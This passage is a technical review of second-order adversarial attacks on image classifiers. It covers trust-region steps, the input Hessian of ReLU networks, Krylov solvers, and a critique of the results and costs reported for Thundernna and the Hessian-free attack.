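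The correct multivariate step for raising the loss by L on the tangent plane is Lg/‖g‖², where g is the gradient. Dividing L by each entry of g separately makes each of the d coordinates raise the loss by L, for a total of dL. For example, if L = 0.1 and g = (0.5, −0.1, 0.02), the correct step is about (0.19, −0.04, 0.008), which raises the loss by 0.1. Dividing entry by entry gives (0.2, −1, 5), which raises the loss by 0.3 and is 26 times as long.

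Ye acknowledges that the argument assumes a convex function and that a neural network is not convex. The proof that the integral is convex also contains a sign error. It gives the integral of −log t, where t is the probability of the correct class, as t log t − t, but the correct result is t − t log t, which is concave. The mistake doesn't change the formula, because root-finding doesn't need convexity, but it removes the stated reason for expecting the formula to work well.

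### What one over the gradient does

Since 1/gᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ, Thundernna moves every pixel value in the same direction as FGSM. The sizes are the reverse of what the gradient suggests, because the values with the least effect on the loss move the most. The result also depends on how the attacker fits the perturbation to the budget, which Ye does not specify. The following comparison, which is not in the paper, uses the same three coordinates and an L-infinity budget of 0.1:

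| Perturbation | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Predicted gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient g, for reference | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.02 | |
| 1/g, before fitting | 2 | −10 | 50 | 3 |
| 1/g, rescaled as a whole | 0.004 | −0.02 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| 1/g, each coordinate clipped | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.062 |
| FGSM | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.062 |
| Step along g, rescaled as a whole | 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.004 | 0.052 |

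If the attacker rescales the whole perturbation, the coordinate with the smallest slope uses the full budget and the others hardly move, so the predicted gain is a tenth of FGSM's. The attack would lose far more strength on a real image, where some slopes are likely to be extremely close to zero.

If the attacker clips each coordinate instead, Thundernna becomes FGSM whenever every |1/gᵢ| is at least ε, which means that no slope is steeper than 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, that limit is 10 units of loss per unit of pixel value, which is very steep for a single pixel. The two attacks would then differ only where a slope is exactly zero. FGSM leaves that pixel unchanged, but Thundernna divides one by zero, and clipping the infinite result could produce a full step of ε.

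### The reported results

Ye tested Thundernna on a pretrained ResNet-18 with the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 images, at budgets from 0.1 to 0.5. The paper gives these running times:

| Attack | Time per 50 images | Relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.16 s | 1.0 |
| Thundernna | 0.19 s | 1.2 |
| PGD | 0.909 s | 5.7 |
| Second-order attack | 0.955 s | 6.0 |

At equal budgets, Thundernna had a higher success rate than FGSM, but PGD and the second-order attack did better than Thundernna at every budget. The reported timing is plausible, since Thundernna and FGSM both need one forward and one backward pass. In the paper's text, multi-step attacks take "8 to 9 times" as long as the one-step attack, but in its table they take about six times as long as FGSM and five times as long as Thundernna. A later, reworded version of *Thundernna* repeats both the sentence and the table.

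The advantage over FGSM is hard to explain from the formula. No perturbation within an L-infinity budget increases the linear approximation of the loss more than FGSM's does, so Thundernna can only win where that approximation is inaccurate. It may well be inaccurate at these budgets. If they are L-infinity limits on pixel values between 0 and 1, even the smallest equals about 25 of the 255 levels. FGSM can overshoot at such distances, and an attack that changes most pixel values less might then do better by accident. One can't tell whether this happened without knowing how Ye fitted the perturbations to the budget.

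Ye also reports that Thundernna's success rate fell as the budget grew, and calls this strange and counterintuitive. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the success rate of the best possible attack can't fall as the budget grows. A one-step attack can still do worse because it uses its whole budget without checking whether a shorter step would have worked. The decline therefore suggests that Thundernna was overshooting too. Trying several step lengths along the same direction and keeping any that succeeded would prevent the decline, and would take one forward pass per length.

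## How second-order attacks use curvature

DeepFool, NewtonFool and Thundernna take Newton-style steps without ever using the Hessian. A true second-order attack keeps the curvature term and chooses its step from the whole quadratic model of the loss. With an L2 budget, the problem is to

maximise gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ, subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

In optimisation this is called the trust-region subproblem, because the user trusts the quadratic model only within a limited distance. It can be solved exactly, so the solution is a useful standard for judging the directions published attacks take.

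### The best step on a curved surface

The input Hessian H is symmetric, so it has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Along eigenvector vᵢ, the loss has slope γᵢ = gᵀvᵢ and curvature λᵢ, the corresponding eigenvalue. Moving a distance sᵢ along each eigenvector changes the model's loss by the sum of γᵢsᵢ + ½λᵢsᵢ² over all i.

Suppose the best step uses the whole budget, so it ends on the sphere of radius ε. No small move along the sphere can then raise the loss, which means that the slope of the model at that point, g + Hδ, must point straight outwards, in the direction of δ. For some number λ, therefore, g + Hδ = λδ, or

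(λI − H)δ = g, which gives sᵢ = γᵢ/(λ − λᵢ).

Several values of λ can satisfy this equation for the same budget. The best step has a λ at least as large as the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. With a smaller λ, s₁ would have the opposite sign to γ₁, so the step would move against the gradient along the most curved direction. Reversing that component would raise the loss without changing the step's length or the curvature term. Conversely, if λ is at least λ₁, the gain from δ minus the gain from any other step δ′ of length ε is exactly ½(δ′ − δ)ᵀ(λI − H)(δ′ − δ), which cannot be negative.

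Dividing by λ − λᵢ gives more weight to strongly curved directions. With λ = 10, the step keeps the full gradient component along a direction of curvature 9, but only a tenth of the component along a flat direction.

When the budget is small, λ is large, so λI − H is almost a multiple of the identity and the step follows the gradient. As the budget grows, λ falls towards λ₁ and the step turns towards the top eigenvector, v₁. If the gradient is zero, the best step is εv₁ or −εv₁. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* bases its attack on this case.

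*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) derives the same formula for a different problem. It identifies the pixels that matter most to a classification by finding the change δ that raises the loss most. Instead of limiting the size of δ, it subtracts a penalty, c‖δ‖², from the loss, and the solution is (2cI − H)⁻¹g. The penalised problem has a single maximum if c exceeds half the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the same condition as the one on λ, with λ = 2c.

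### An example with two coordinates

Suppose the gradient is (0.4, 2.7), the curvature is 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and the budget is 0.5. Taking λ = 10 gives the step (0.4/1, 2.7/9) = (0.4, 0.3), whose length is exactly 0.5. The table compares this step with others of the same length.

| Direction | Step | Change in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.073, 0.495) | 1.511 |
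| Best step, (λI − H)⁻¹g | (0.400, 0.300) | 1.735 |
| Top eigenvector | (0.500, 0) | 1.325 |
| H⁻¹g | (0.008, 0.500) | 1.478 |
| −H⁻¹g | (−0.008, −0.500) | −1.228 |

The gradient points almost entirely along the second coordinate, where the surface is steep but nearly straight. The best step moves mostly along the first coordinate, where the slope starts gentle but increases quickly, and it gains 15% more than a step along the gradient.

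### The Newton direction

The Newton direction H⁻¹g does slightly worse than the plain gradient in this example, although it uses the exact Hessian. It divides each gradient component by the curvature along that coordinate, so it shrinks the first component by a factor of nine when the attacker should enlarge it.

*A simple and practical adaptive trust-region method* (2024) explains that Newton's method finds its direction by minimising the second-order Taylor model. Setting the model's slope to zero gives δ = −H⁻¹g. If every curvature is positive, the model is a bowl and this step leads to the bottom, where the modelled loss is lowest. The step divides by the curvature because, for a given slope, the bottom is closer in directions where the bowl curves more sharply.

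*Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* sets the derivative to zero in this way to find a maximum, then drops the minus sign. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* also defines its two second-order attacks with a plus sign. L2HESS rescales H⁻¹g to length ε, and FHSM multiplies the sign of H⁻¹g by ε. The plus sign moves these attacks uphill when the curvatures are positive, but directly away from the minimum, which is not the direction of fastest increase.

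Newton's formula, δ = −H⁻¹g, gives the attacker's best step when the curvature is negative in every direction and the peak lies within the budget. The step then ends at the peak, with λ = 0.

An L-infinity budget makes the subproblem much harder. If all curvatures are positive, the best step is at a corner of the box, and the box around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners. No efficient general method is known for finding the best one. FHSM uses the sign of H⁻¹g as a rule of thumb. In the two-coordinate example, this gives the same step as FGSM.

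### What repeated gradients already do

PGD can solve the same subproblem using gradients alone. Suppose an L2 attacker takes the gradient at the current perturbed image and moves to the point of the sphere that lies in that direction from the original image. On the quadratic model, the gradient at x + δ is g + Hδ, so the new perturbation is

ε(g + Hδ)/‖g + Hδ‖.

When the perturbation stops changing, g + Hδ is parallel to δ, which is the condition for the best step. In the example, the first gradient step gains 1.511. Five more gradients, which take ten passes, raise the gain to 1.568, 1.643, 1.701, 1.727 and finally 1.733, within 0.1% of the optimum. If the curvatures are all positive, none of these steps can lower the loss in the quadratic model, because the quadratic lies above each of its tangent planes.

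Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, derive a formula for plain gradient ascent, without normalisation or projection. After m steps of size α, the component along eigenvector vᵢ is

sᵢ = γᵢ[(1 + αλᵢ)ᵐ − 1]/λᵢ.

Each step multiplies the gradient's component along vᵢ by 1 + αλᵢ, so the components along the most curved directions grow fastest. In the example with α = 0.05, the perturbation's first coordinate is 15% of its second after one step and slightly larger than its second after ten steps. As the number of steps increases, the perturbation therefore shifts from the gradient direction toward the top eigenvector, as the exact solution does when the budget increases.

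The formula assumes that few ReLUs switch on or off during the attack. Cheng and colleagues report that the formula closely matched the real perturbations on sixteen ReLU networks. Multi-step gradient attacks thus respond correctly to curvature, so a second-order attack needs some further advantage to justify its extra passes.

### Working without the matrix

Computing the full Hessian H is slow even for small images. *Deferred Poisoning* (2024) reports that it takes about eight seconds for a CIFAR-10 image on an NVIDIA 3090 Ti. Practical attacks instead use Hessian-vector products, each of which takes two passes when computed with finite differences.

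Power iteration finds the top eigenvector. The attacker starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along vᵢ by λᵢ, so the component with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. With eigenvalues of 9 and 1, two components that start equal are in a ratio of 9 to 1 after one round and 81 to 1 after two. Convergence is slow if the two largest eigenvalues are close. The method finds the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, so if curvature can be negative, it may return the direction of most negative curvature.

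Conjugate gradients solve a linear system such as (λI − H)δ = g, provided that all the matrix's eigenvalues are positive. Each iteration takes one product. After k iterations, the answer is the best one available in the Krylov subspace, which consists of all combinations of

g, Hg, H²g, …, Hᵏ⁻¹g.

Apart from rounding error, the method gives an exact answer after as many iterations as the matrix has distinct eigenvalues. However, the attacker doesn't know λ in advance and may have to try several values.

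The Steihaug–Toint variant of conjugate gradient enforces the length limit itself. *SUPN* (2025) uses it to train networks, where it needs only Hessian-vector products. The method is designed for minimisation, so an attacker would apply it to the negative of the loss. When it meets a direction of negative curvature, it follows that direction to the edge of the region and stops. If the loss curves upwards along the gradient, its negative curves downwards, so the method stops after its first direction and returns the ordinary L2 gradient step.

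The Lanczos algorithm avoids this problem. It builds a set of k perpendicular directions that span the Krylov subspace and records the curvature within that subspace in a k × k matrix. The attacker then solves the trust-region subproblem in k dimensions, where finding λ takes almost no computation, and converts the answer back into an image. The attacker can reuse the same k Hessian-vector products for every perturbation budget.

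The Hessian-free attack uses a third Krylov method, GMRES, which finds the combination δ that brings Hδ as close as possible to g. This δ approximates the Newton direction H⁻¹g, which gives too little weight to curvature. A more accurate solution brings the attack closer to that direction.

### Adjusting the size of the step

The quadratic model may be accurate for a step of length 0.1 but useless for one of length 1. In *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) therefore limit each step to a trust-region radius, which they adjust as the attack proceeds. This radius is separate from the perturbation budget, which limits the total change to the image. They use the quadratic model to approximate the correct class's lead over a chosen wrong class, rather than the loss, and look for the step within that radius that reduces the lead most.

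After each step, the attacker divides the actual change in the lead by the change the model predicted. If the ratio is above 0.9, the model was accurate and the radius grows by a fixed factor. If it is below 0.5, the model was poor and the radius shrinks by the same factor. Otherwise, the radius stays the same. For example, if the model predicted a drop of 2 and the lead fell by 1.9, the ratio is 0.95 and the next step can be longer. If the lead fell by only 0.8, the ratio is 0.4 and the next step must be shorter. This test adds no passes, because the attacker already has to run the network at the new point to compute the next gradient.

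Despite its name, Yao and colleagues' trust region attack is first-order in most of their experiments. The class scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so the gap between two scores has a second derivative of zero almost everywhere. Yao and colleagues therefore drop the Hessian term, which leaves a gradient attack with an adaptive step size. They test the second-order version, which uses the Lanczos method, only on networks with the smooth Swish activation, and report that it takes significantly more computation.

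### The Hessian of a ReLU network

The loss of a ReLU network gets its curvature from the cross-entropy formula. Let z be the class scores, p the corresponding probabilities, and y the correct class. The loss is −z_y + log(Σ exp(zᵢ)). With respect to the scores, its slope is pᵢ − 1 for the correct class and pᵢ for every other class, and its matrix of second derivatives is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

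Let J be the Jacobian of the scores, a c × d matrix whose rows are the gradients of the class scores with respect to the image. Applying the chain rule twice gives

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ (slope of the loss in zᵢ) × (Hessian of zᵢ).

Except at the kinks where ReLUs switch, each score is locally linear and its Hessian is zero. The second term disappears, leaving

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

*Hessian-based Analysis* proves that this matrix never has a negative eigenvalue and that its rank, the number of independent directions with curvature, is at most the number of classes. Both results follow from reading the formula as a variance. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that diag(p) − ppᵀ is the covariance matrix of a categorical variable. If the class scores change at rates r₁, …, r_c as the image moves along a direction u, the curvature of the loss along u is

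Σ pᵢrᵢ² − (Σ pᵢrᵢ)²,

which is the variance of those rates under the network's own probabilities.

For example, suppose the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first class is correct, and the scores change at rates of −1, 3 and 0. The average rate, weighted by probability, is −0.1, so the slope of the loss is −0.1 − (−1) = 0.9. The average squared rate, weighted the same way, is 2.5, so the curvature is 2.5 − (−0.1)² = 2.49.

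A variance is never negative, so the loss never bends downwards between kinks. The variance is zero when all the scores change at the same rate, because adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. This removes one more direction, so the rank is at most c − 1. On CIFAR-10, the loss curves along at most nine of the 3,072 independent directions.

### What the low rank means for an attacker

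An attacker can build H from first derivatives alone. One forward pass gives p and one backward pass per class gives J, for a total of 11 passes on CIFAR-10. DeepFool computes the same class gradients when it considers every class, so at a given image, a second-order attack on a ReLU network uses no information about the network beyond what DeepFool uses, but combines it differently.

Singla and colleagues use this structure to find the eigenvectors of H from a matrix with one row and column per class. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the calculation took 4.2 seconds on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti. The full Hessian would have about 2,400 times as many entries as the CIFAR-10 matrix that took eight seconds to form directly on a newer processor. The following pass counts are for one step on a ten-class CIFAR-10 network, with finite differences for the products:

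| Method | Result | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | g | 2 |
| Power iteration, k rounds | top eigenvector | 2 + 2k |
| Conjugate gradients, k iterations | solution for one λ | 2 + 2k |
| Lanczos, k products | best step for any budget | 2 + 2k; at most 20 for a ReLU network |
| One backward pass per class | all of H, ReLU networks only | 11 |
| Hessian column by column | all of H | 6,146 |

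The limit of 20 for Lanczos holds because the gradient lies in the same nine-dimensional space as the curvature, so the Krylov subspace cannot have more than nine dimensions. In the Hessian-free attack, GMRES needed 65 to 117 dimensions on CIFAR-10 at the accuracy settings recommended in the attack's paper, which means roughly 130 to 240 passes per step. The attack was tested on a ResNet-18, a ReLU network, so with exact Hessian-vector products GMRES would have needed at most nine dimensions.

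The extra dimensions probably come from errors in the finite differences. The paper recommends moving the image by no more than 10⁻⁵ times the gradient. If the gradient at a pixel is 0.01, the pixel's value changes by at most 10⁻⁷, while neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 0.5 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Rounding distorts the difference between the two gradients, and GMRES uses more Hessian-vector products to fit the noise.

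A low-rank matrix also has no inverse, so H⁻¹g is undefined for these networks. The equation Hδ = g still has solutions, but solving it divides any error in a flat direction by zero, or by a tiny number if the attacker adds a small constant to the diagonal. *Hessian-based Analysis* used conjugate gradients for its Newton attacks and attributes numerical problems on CIFAR-10 to the low rank. The trust-region equation avoids this problem when λ is larger than λ₁, because every eigenvalue of λI − H is then positive and those in the flat directions equal λ.

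With only two classes, curvature doesn't change the direction of the best step, because all the curvature lies along the gradient. If w is the gradient of the wrong class's score minus the gradient of the correct class's score, then g = (1 − p_y)w and H = p_y(1 − p_y)wwᵀ.

When a network with many classes is confident, its curvature tends to be greatest along the gradient. Singla and colleagues consider a network that gives each of the c − 1 wrong classes the same tiny probability q. If p is the vector of class probabilities, the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ has one eigenvalue of about cq, and its other non-zero eigenvalues are about q. With 1,000 classes, one direction in the space of scores therefore has about a thousand times the curvature of any other. Jᵀ, the transposed Jacobian of the scores with respect to the input, maps that direction to the direction of the gradient. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs,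 they found that the first-order and second-order solutions were nearly the same where the network was confident but could differ substantially where it was not. An attacker starting from a confidently classified image should therefore gain little from curvature at first, and more as the image approaches a boundary between classes.

### Kinks

The formula for H leaves out the points where ReLUs switch. For instance, a ReLU network can compute −|t| as −max(0, t) − max(0, −t), which peaks at zero but has a second derivative of zero everywhere else. An attacker at t = −0.1 measures an upward slope and zero curvature, so it cannot tell that the slope reverses at zero. *Hessian-based Analysis* points out that, for the same reason, the loss need not be convex even though H has no negative eigenvalues at almost every point.

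The quadratic model of a ReLU network's loss therefore never peaks inside the perturbation budget. It always predicts that the largest allowed step is best, but in practice attacks on these networks often overshoot.

Finite differences can detect a kink if the two gradients come from opposite sides of it. For the function −|t| at t = −0.1, a difference over a distance of 0.05 gives zero curvature. Over 0.2, the slope changes from 1 to −1, giving a curvature of −10. A wide difference can be a better guide to how the loss behaves over the length of an attack, although it estimates the second derivative at a point poorly.

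Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, measure this larger-scale curvature systematically in order to explain how pairs of input features interact. Averaging the Hessian of a ReLU network's score over random nearby points doesn't help, since it is zero at almost every one. They instead average the function itself over Gaussian noise and take the Hessian of the result. For −|t| with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the curvature at the peak is about −8. If the noise vector η has standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the smoothed Hessian is the average of

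η∇f(x + η)ᵀ/σ²,

so estimating it takes one gradient per sample and no second derivatives. An attacker could put this matrix into the trust-region equation in place of H, although averaging out the noise would take many gradients.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, estimate curvature along a single direction, the sign vector p = sign(g), for use in adversarial training. They compare the slope along p before and after a step of roughly size α₀. If the slope falls to a fraction v of its original value, a quadratic model puts the peak at a distance of

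α₀/(1 − v).

For example, if a step of four pixel levels reduces the slope by 40%, the peak should be ten levels away. This is the one-dimensional Newton step for a maximum. If the slope doesn't fall, the method uses a preset maximum distance. SORA averages v over successive training batches and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the estimated distance. The estimate adds almost no computation, because training already needs the network's gradients at both points.

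### Smooth activations

With a smooth activation such as Swish or softplus, the class scores are curved too, and the second term in the formula for H returns. For a network with one hidden layer and scores of the form Σ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x), the Hessian of a score is

Σ aⱼσ″(wⱼ·x)wⱼwⱼᵀ,

with one term for each neuron j. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derive the general version, which adds up similar terms from every hidden layer.

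The coefficients aⱼ can be negative, so the loss can curve downwards and the quadratic model can have a peak within the perturbation budget. The Hessian's rank can exceed the number of classes, so one backward pass per class no longer gives the whole matrix, and the attacker has to use Hessian-vector products. The conjugate gradient method also becomes unreliable for solving Hδ = g, because it requires positive eigenvalues.

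If the activation's second derivative is bounded, Singla and Feizi can calculate limits on the curvature that hold for every possible input. These limits extend the condition on λ from the quadratic model to the network itself. Let f be the correct class's lead and let m be a negative number below every eigenvalue of its Hessian. To minimise f within an L2 distance ρ of the original image x₀, they minimise

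f(x) + ½η(‖x − x₀‖² − ρ²).

If the penalty weight η is at least −m, the penalty outweighs any downward curvature and the problem is convex, so gradient descent can find its global minimum. The attack then uses the η that makes this minimum as high as possible. If the resulting image is exactly distance ρ from the original, it is provably the strongest attack within the budget.

A second-order attack can use the same reasoning to look for the closest point on the decision boundary. On MNIST networks with two, three and four layers, one such attack found a provably closest point for 44%, 23% and 20% of the images. The method depends on tight bounds on the network's curvature, and without special training these bounds can be very loose, especially for deep networks.

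## What second-order attacks gained in experiments

Most published second-order attacks follow the Newton direction H⁻¹g, even though it is biased against strongly curved directions. Only experiments can show whether these attacks still fool a network on more images than gradient attacks do, and whether the difference justifies the extra passes through the network.

### Newton steps against undefended networks

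The most direct comparison is in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, where each of the two Newton attacks has a one-step gradient counterpart with the same budget. FHSM's counterpart is FGSM, and that of L2HESS is a single L2 gradient step. The targets were two undefended convolutional networks. The L-infinity and L2 budgets were 0.1 and 2.8 on MNIST, and 0.02 and 1.2 on CIFAR-10. These are the accuracies under each attack:

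| Attack | Budget | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.32% | 79.46% |
| FGSM | L-infinity | 60.37% | 15.25% |
| FHSM | L-infinity | 82.04% | 29.64% |
| FGSM, ten iterations | L-infinity | 77.27% | 4.46% |
| Gradient step | L2 | 14.32% | 12.37% |
| L2HESS | L2 | 33.21% | 22.93% |

In all four pairs, the Newton attack was weaker than the gradient attack, leaving 11 to 22 percentage points more images correctly classified. It also needed more computation. The paper's appendix nevertheless describes second-order attacks as doing well on MNIST and calls them weaker only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, ten FGSM iterations lowered accuracy less than one did, which suggests a badly chosen step size.

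One of the two possible reasons the appendix gives for the CIFAR-10 results is the low rank of the input Hessian, which causes numerical problems for the conjugate-gradient solver. MNIST also has ten classes, so the same problem should arise there, and the table suggests that it did.

The other explanation is that the best attack would push the image towards the decision boundary instead of just raising the loss. The size of the loss's derivatives is a poor guide to vulnerability. In the same paper, two CIFAR-10 networks differed only in training batch size, 32 or 512. On test images, the batch-512 network had a smaller top Hessian eigenvalue (100 against 235) and a smaller gradient (10 against 24). Yet FGSM at a budget of 0.02 left it with 12.9% accuracy, compared with 31.2% for the batch-32 network. But this explanation can't account for Newton steps doing worse than gradient steps, because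 both try to raise the same loss. The Newton direction's bias against curved directions is a more likely reason.

Second-order examples were not better for training either. *Hessian-based Analysis* used each attack for ten more epochs of training on CIFAR-10, then tested the resulting networks on adversarial images made for the original network. The network trained on FHSM images classified 62.75% of the FHSM test images correctly, while the one trained on FGSM images classified 66.04% correctly without having seen any FHSM images in training.

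### When the gradient is close to zero

The attack in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* assumes that the gradient is tiny, which is where curvature should help most. It draws a random direction of length 1, uses it to approximate the best second-order direction, and then moves the image with PGD updates.

If the gradient at x is zero, getting curvature information takes little computation. In the quadratic model, the gradient at x + hd is hHd, where H is the Hessian, so computing one gradient at a randomly shifted point completes one round of power iteration. PGD gets the same information when it starts from a random point x + δ₀, where the gradient is Hδ₀. A zero gradient would therefore defeat FGSM but not PGD with a random start. Zero gradients also can't be the rule in practice, since FGSM succeeded on 35.7% of images against the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry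 and colleagues.

Li, Wang and colleagues presented the attack in 2018 together with a defence, in a paper later titled *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*. The defence makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, and chooses the class the network predicts most often. From the shares of the two most common classes, they calculate an L2 distance within which no attack can change the result. Singla and Feizi prove that such defences, known as randomised smoothing, also bound the network's curvature, which limits what a second-order attack could exploit.

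Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the attack separately in *Developing Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training*, where they call it ASOD. They reimplemented it from the published description because its code was not public. ASOD reduced accuracy further than 20 steps of PGD on all twelve defended CIFAR-10 networks in their study. It beat AutoAttack on only two of them, both trained with PGD, and by less than one percentage point.

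### The Hessian-free attack against defended networks

The best results for any second-order attack are those that Qian and colleagues report for their own Hessian-free attack. Their article is the journal version of *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, with the same accuracy tables. All attacks had an L-infinity budget of 8/255. These are the accuracies of some of their ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10:

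| Training | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | ASOD | Hessian-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.59% | 0.14% | 0.05% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| PGD | 50.96% | 42.86% | 40.59% | 40.32% | 38.19% |
| TRADES | 53.06% | 45.38% | 41.34% | 43.49% | 40.26% |
| SOAR | 55.70% | 56.06% | 19.66% | 45.08% | 35.45% |
| Hessian-free | 56.24% | 54.72% | 45.98% | 47.73% | 49.27% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The last row is for a network trained on examples from the Hessian-free attack.

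On the PGD-trained network, the Hessian-free attack lowered accuracy 4.7 points further than PGD and 2.4 points further than AutoAttack. Across the twelve defended CIFAR-10 networks, some of them wider, it beat AutoAttack on eight, by at most 3.5 points, and lost on four. Qian and colleagues mention only two of these losses, on the SOAR networks. The other two were on the networks trained on Hessian-free examples, where AutoAttack lowered accuracy 3.3 and 3.9 points further. Testing those two networks with the Hessian-free attack alone would overestimate their robustness.

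SOAR shows a larger failure of the same kind. Twenty PGD steps did slightly less damage to the SOAR network than a single FGSM step, which is a common sign of gradient masking. The Hessian-free attack beat PGD by 21 points but fell 16 points short of AutoAttack. It estimates curvature from gradients, so misleading gradients can weaken it too.

### The price of four iterations

Qian and colleagues say that their attack needs fewer than four iterations to compete with PGD at 7 or 20. This compares very different amounts of work. A PGD iteration needs one gradient, but a Hessian-free iteration needs about m + 1, where m is the dimension of the Krylov subspace. The tolerance they recommend for GMRES is between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At the looser end, their measured values of m imply the following costs:

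| Dataset | Values per image | m | Gradients in four iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 43 | 176 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 65 | 264 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 746 | 2,988 |

On CIFAR-10, four iterations therefore take about 13 times as many gradients as 20 PGD steps. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, m rises to 117 and the total to 472 gradients. Even at 10⁻¹, a far looser tolerance than they recommend, m is 22 and four iterations take 92 gradients. Elsewhere they write that m = 15 is enough for small images, but none of their measurements supports this.

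The researchers acknowledge that the number of iterations does not fully measure computation, but they attribute their attack's longer iterations to linear combinations and small matrix multiplications. Their own complexity analysis also includes a forward and a backward pass for each of the m dimensions, and these passes account for most of the computation. On an RTX 3090 GPU, their attack took an hour longer than AutoAttack on all of CIFAR-10, though they do not give the total time for either.

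The attack also needs a lot of memory because GMRES has to keep all m directions, although Qian and colleagues write that it needs no extra storage. Keeping 746 directions of 150,528 numbers each takes about 450 MB per ImageNet picture, or 57 GB for a batch of 128. They chose GMRES because they treated the Hessian as non-symmetric. The exact Hessian is symmetric, so they could have used a solver that keeps only a few directions at a time.

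Most of these passes may be unnecessary, because exact Hessian-vector products would limit m to nine on a ten-class ReLU network. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, yet the measured m is larger for CIFAR-10, whose images have more values. This fits the suggestion that most of the dimensions come from rounding errors. Qian and colleagues did not measure the rank, however, so this is an inference, and some of the extra dimensions could reflect kinks between the points where they took gradients. If most of the dimensions do come from rounding errors, an attacker could get the same direction, or a less noisy one, with about a seventh of the passes.

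The accuracies in the main table may not come from these settings. When Qian and colleagues varied the tolerance on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the recommended values reduced accuracy to a little under 16%. In the main table, accuracy under attack is 0.08% for the same kind of network, so the attack probably ran longer there or used a different step size.

### Reasons for caution about the gains

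Several other results in the article are hard to accept as reported. On MNIST, with a stated budget of 8/255 (about 0.03), FGSM reduced an undefended ResNet-18 to 0.07% accuracy. In *Hessian-based Analysis*, FGSM with a budget three times as large left 60% accuracy. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 of Qian and colleagues kept only 49.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% at a budget of 0.3 against an attack that used 2,000 gradients per image. Either the stated budget is wrong or the networks were unusually weak. The defended networks classified only 81% to 89% of clean digits correctly, which suggests a problem with training.

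On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the Hessian-free attack reduced the accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 to 40.31%, compared with 48.66% for AutoAttack. An eight-point improvement would be remarkable, since MALT, which chooses its target classes more carefully, improved on AutoAttack by at most 0.07 points across nine defended networks. The two results don't contradict each other because the networks were different, but a gain this large needs replication on public models.

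The article also claims a proof that the attack is superior to PGD. The proof bounds the gap between the highest loss within the budget and the loss that the attack reaches by

2ε‖g‖ + 2ε²‖H‖ + ε³M/3,

where M limits the third derivatives. By the Taylor expansion, however, no perturbation within the budget changes the loss by more than ε‖g‖ + ½ε²‖H‖ + ε³M/6. Any two perturbations therefore satisfy the bound, including PGD's, and so does leaving the image unchanged. The bound gives no reason to prefer one attack to another.

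Qian and colleagues also claim that Hessian-free perturbations are harder to see. They measure this with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for smaller changes. They report 74.7 decibels for FGSM on CIFAR-10, but moving every pixel value by eight levels gives about 30. If the error is only in scale, the differences between attacks still hold. The Hessian-free attack's ratio is 5.4 decibels above PGD's, which would make its perturbations a little over half as large in L2. That is plausible because the attack does not change every pixel value by the same amount, but a smaller L2 size is no advantage under an L-infinity budget.

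The evidence from training is stronger because the trained networks can all be tested with the same attack, AutoAttack. Under it, the ResNet-18 trained on Hessian-free examples kept 45.98% accuracy, compared with 40.59% for the PGD-trained one and 41.34% for TRADES. But PGD training used seven gradients per image, while a single Hessian-free iteration takes 66 at the recommended tolerance. Qian and colleagues did not train a network with PGD using as much computation, so the benefit could come from curvature or from the extra computation.

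### Smoothing matters more than curvature

Torop and colleagues provide a cleaner test of what the Hessian adds, because they solve the quadratic problem with an L2 limit instead of taking a Newton step. To make this practical, they keep only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and solve the smaller problem exactly. Their attacks lower the probability of the class that the network predicts. They compare the ordinary gradient and Hessian with versions smoothed by averaging over Gaussian noise. These are the shares of 200 CIFAR-10 images for which an undefended ResNet-18 kept its original prediction:

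| L2 size of change | Gradient | Gradient and Hessian | Smoothed gradient | Smoothed gradient and Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69.0% | 68.0% | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| 0.2 | 51.5% | 51.5% | 42.0% | 38.5% |
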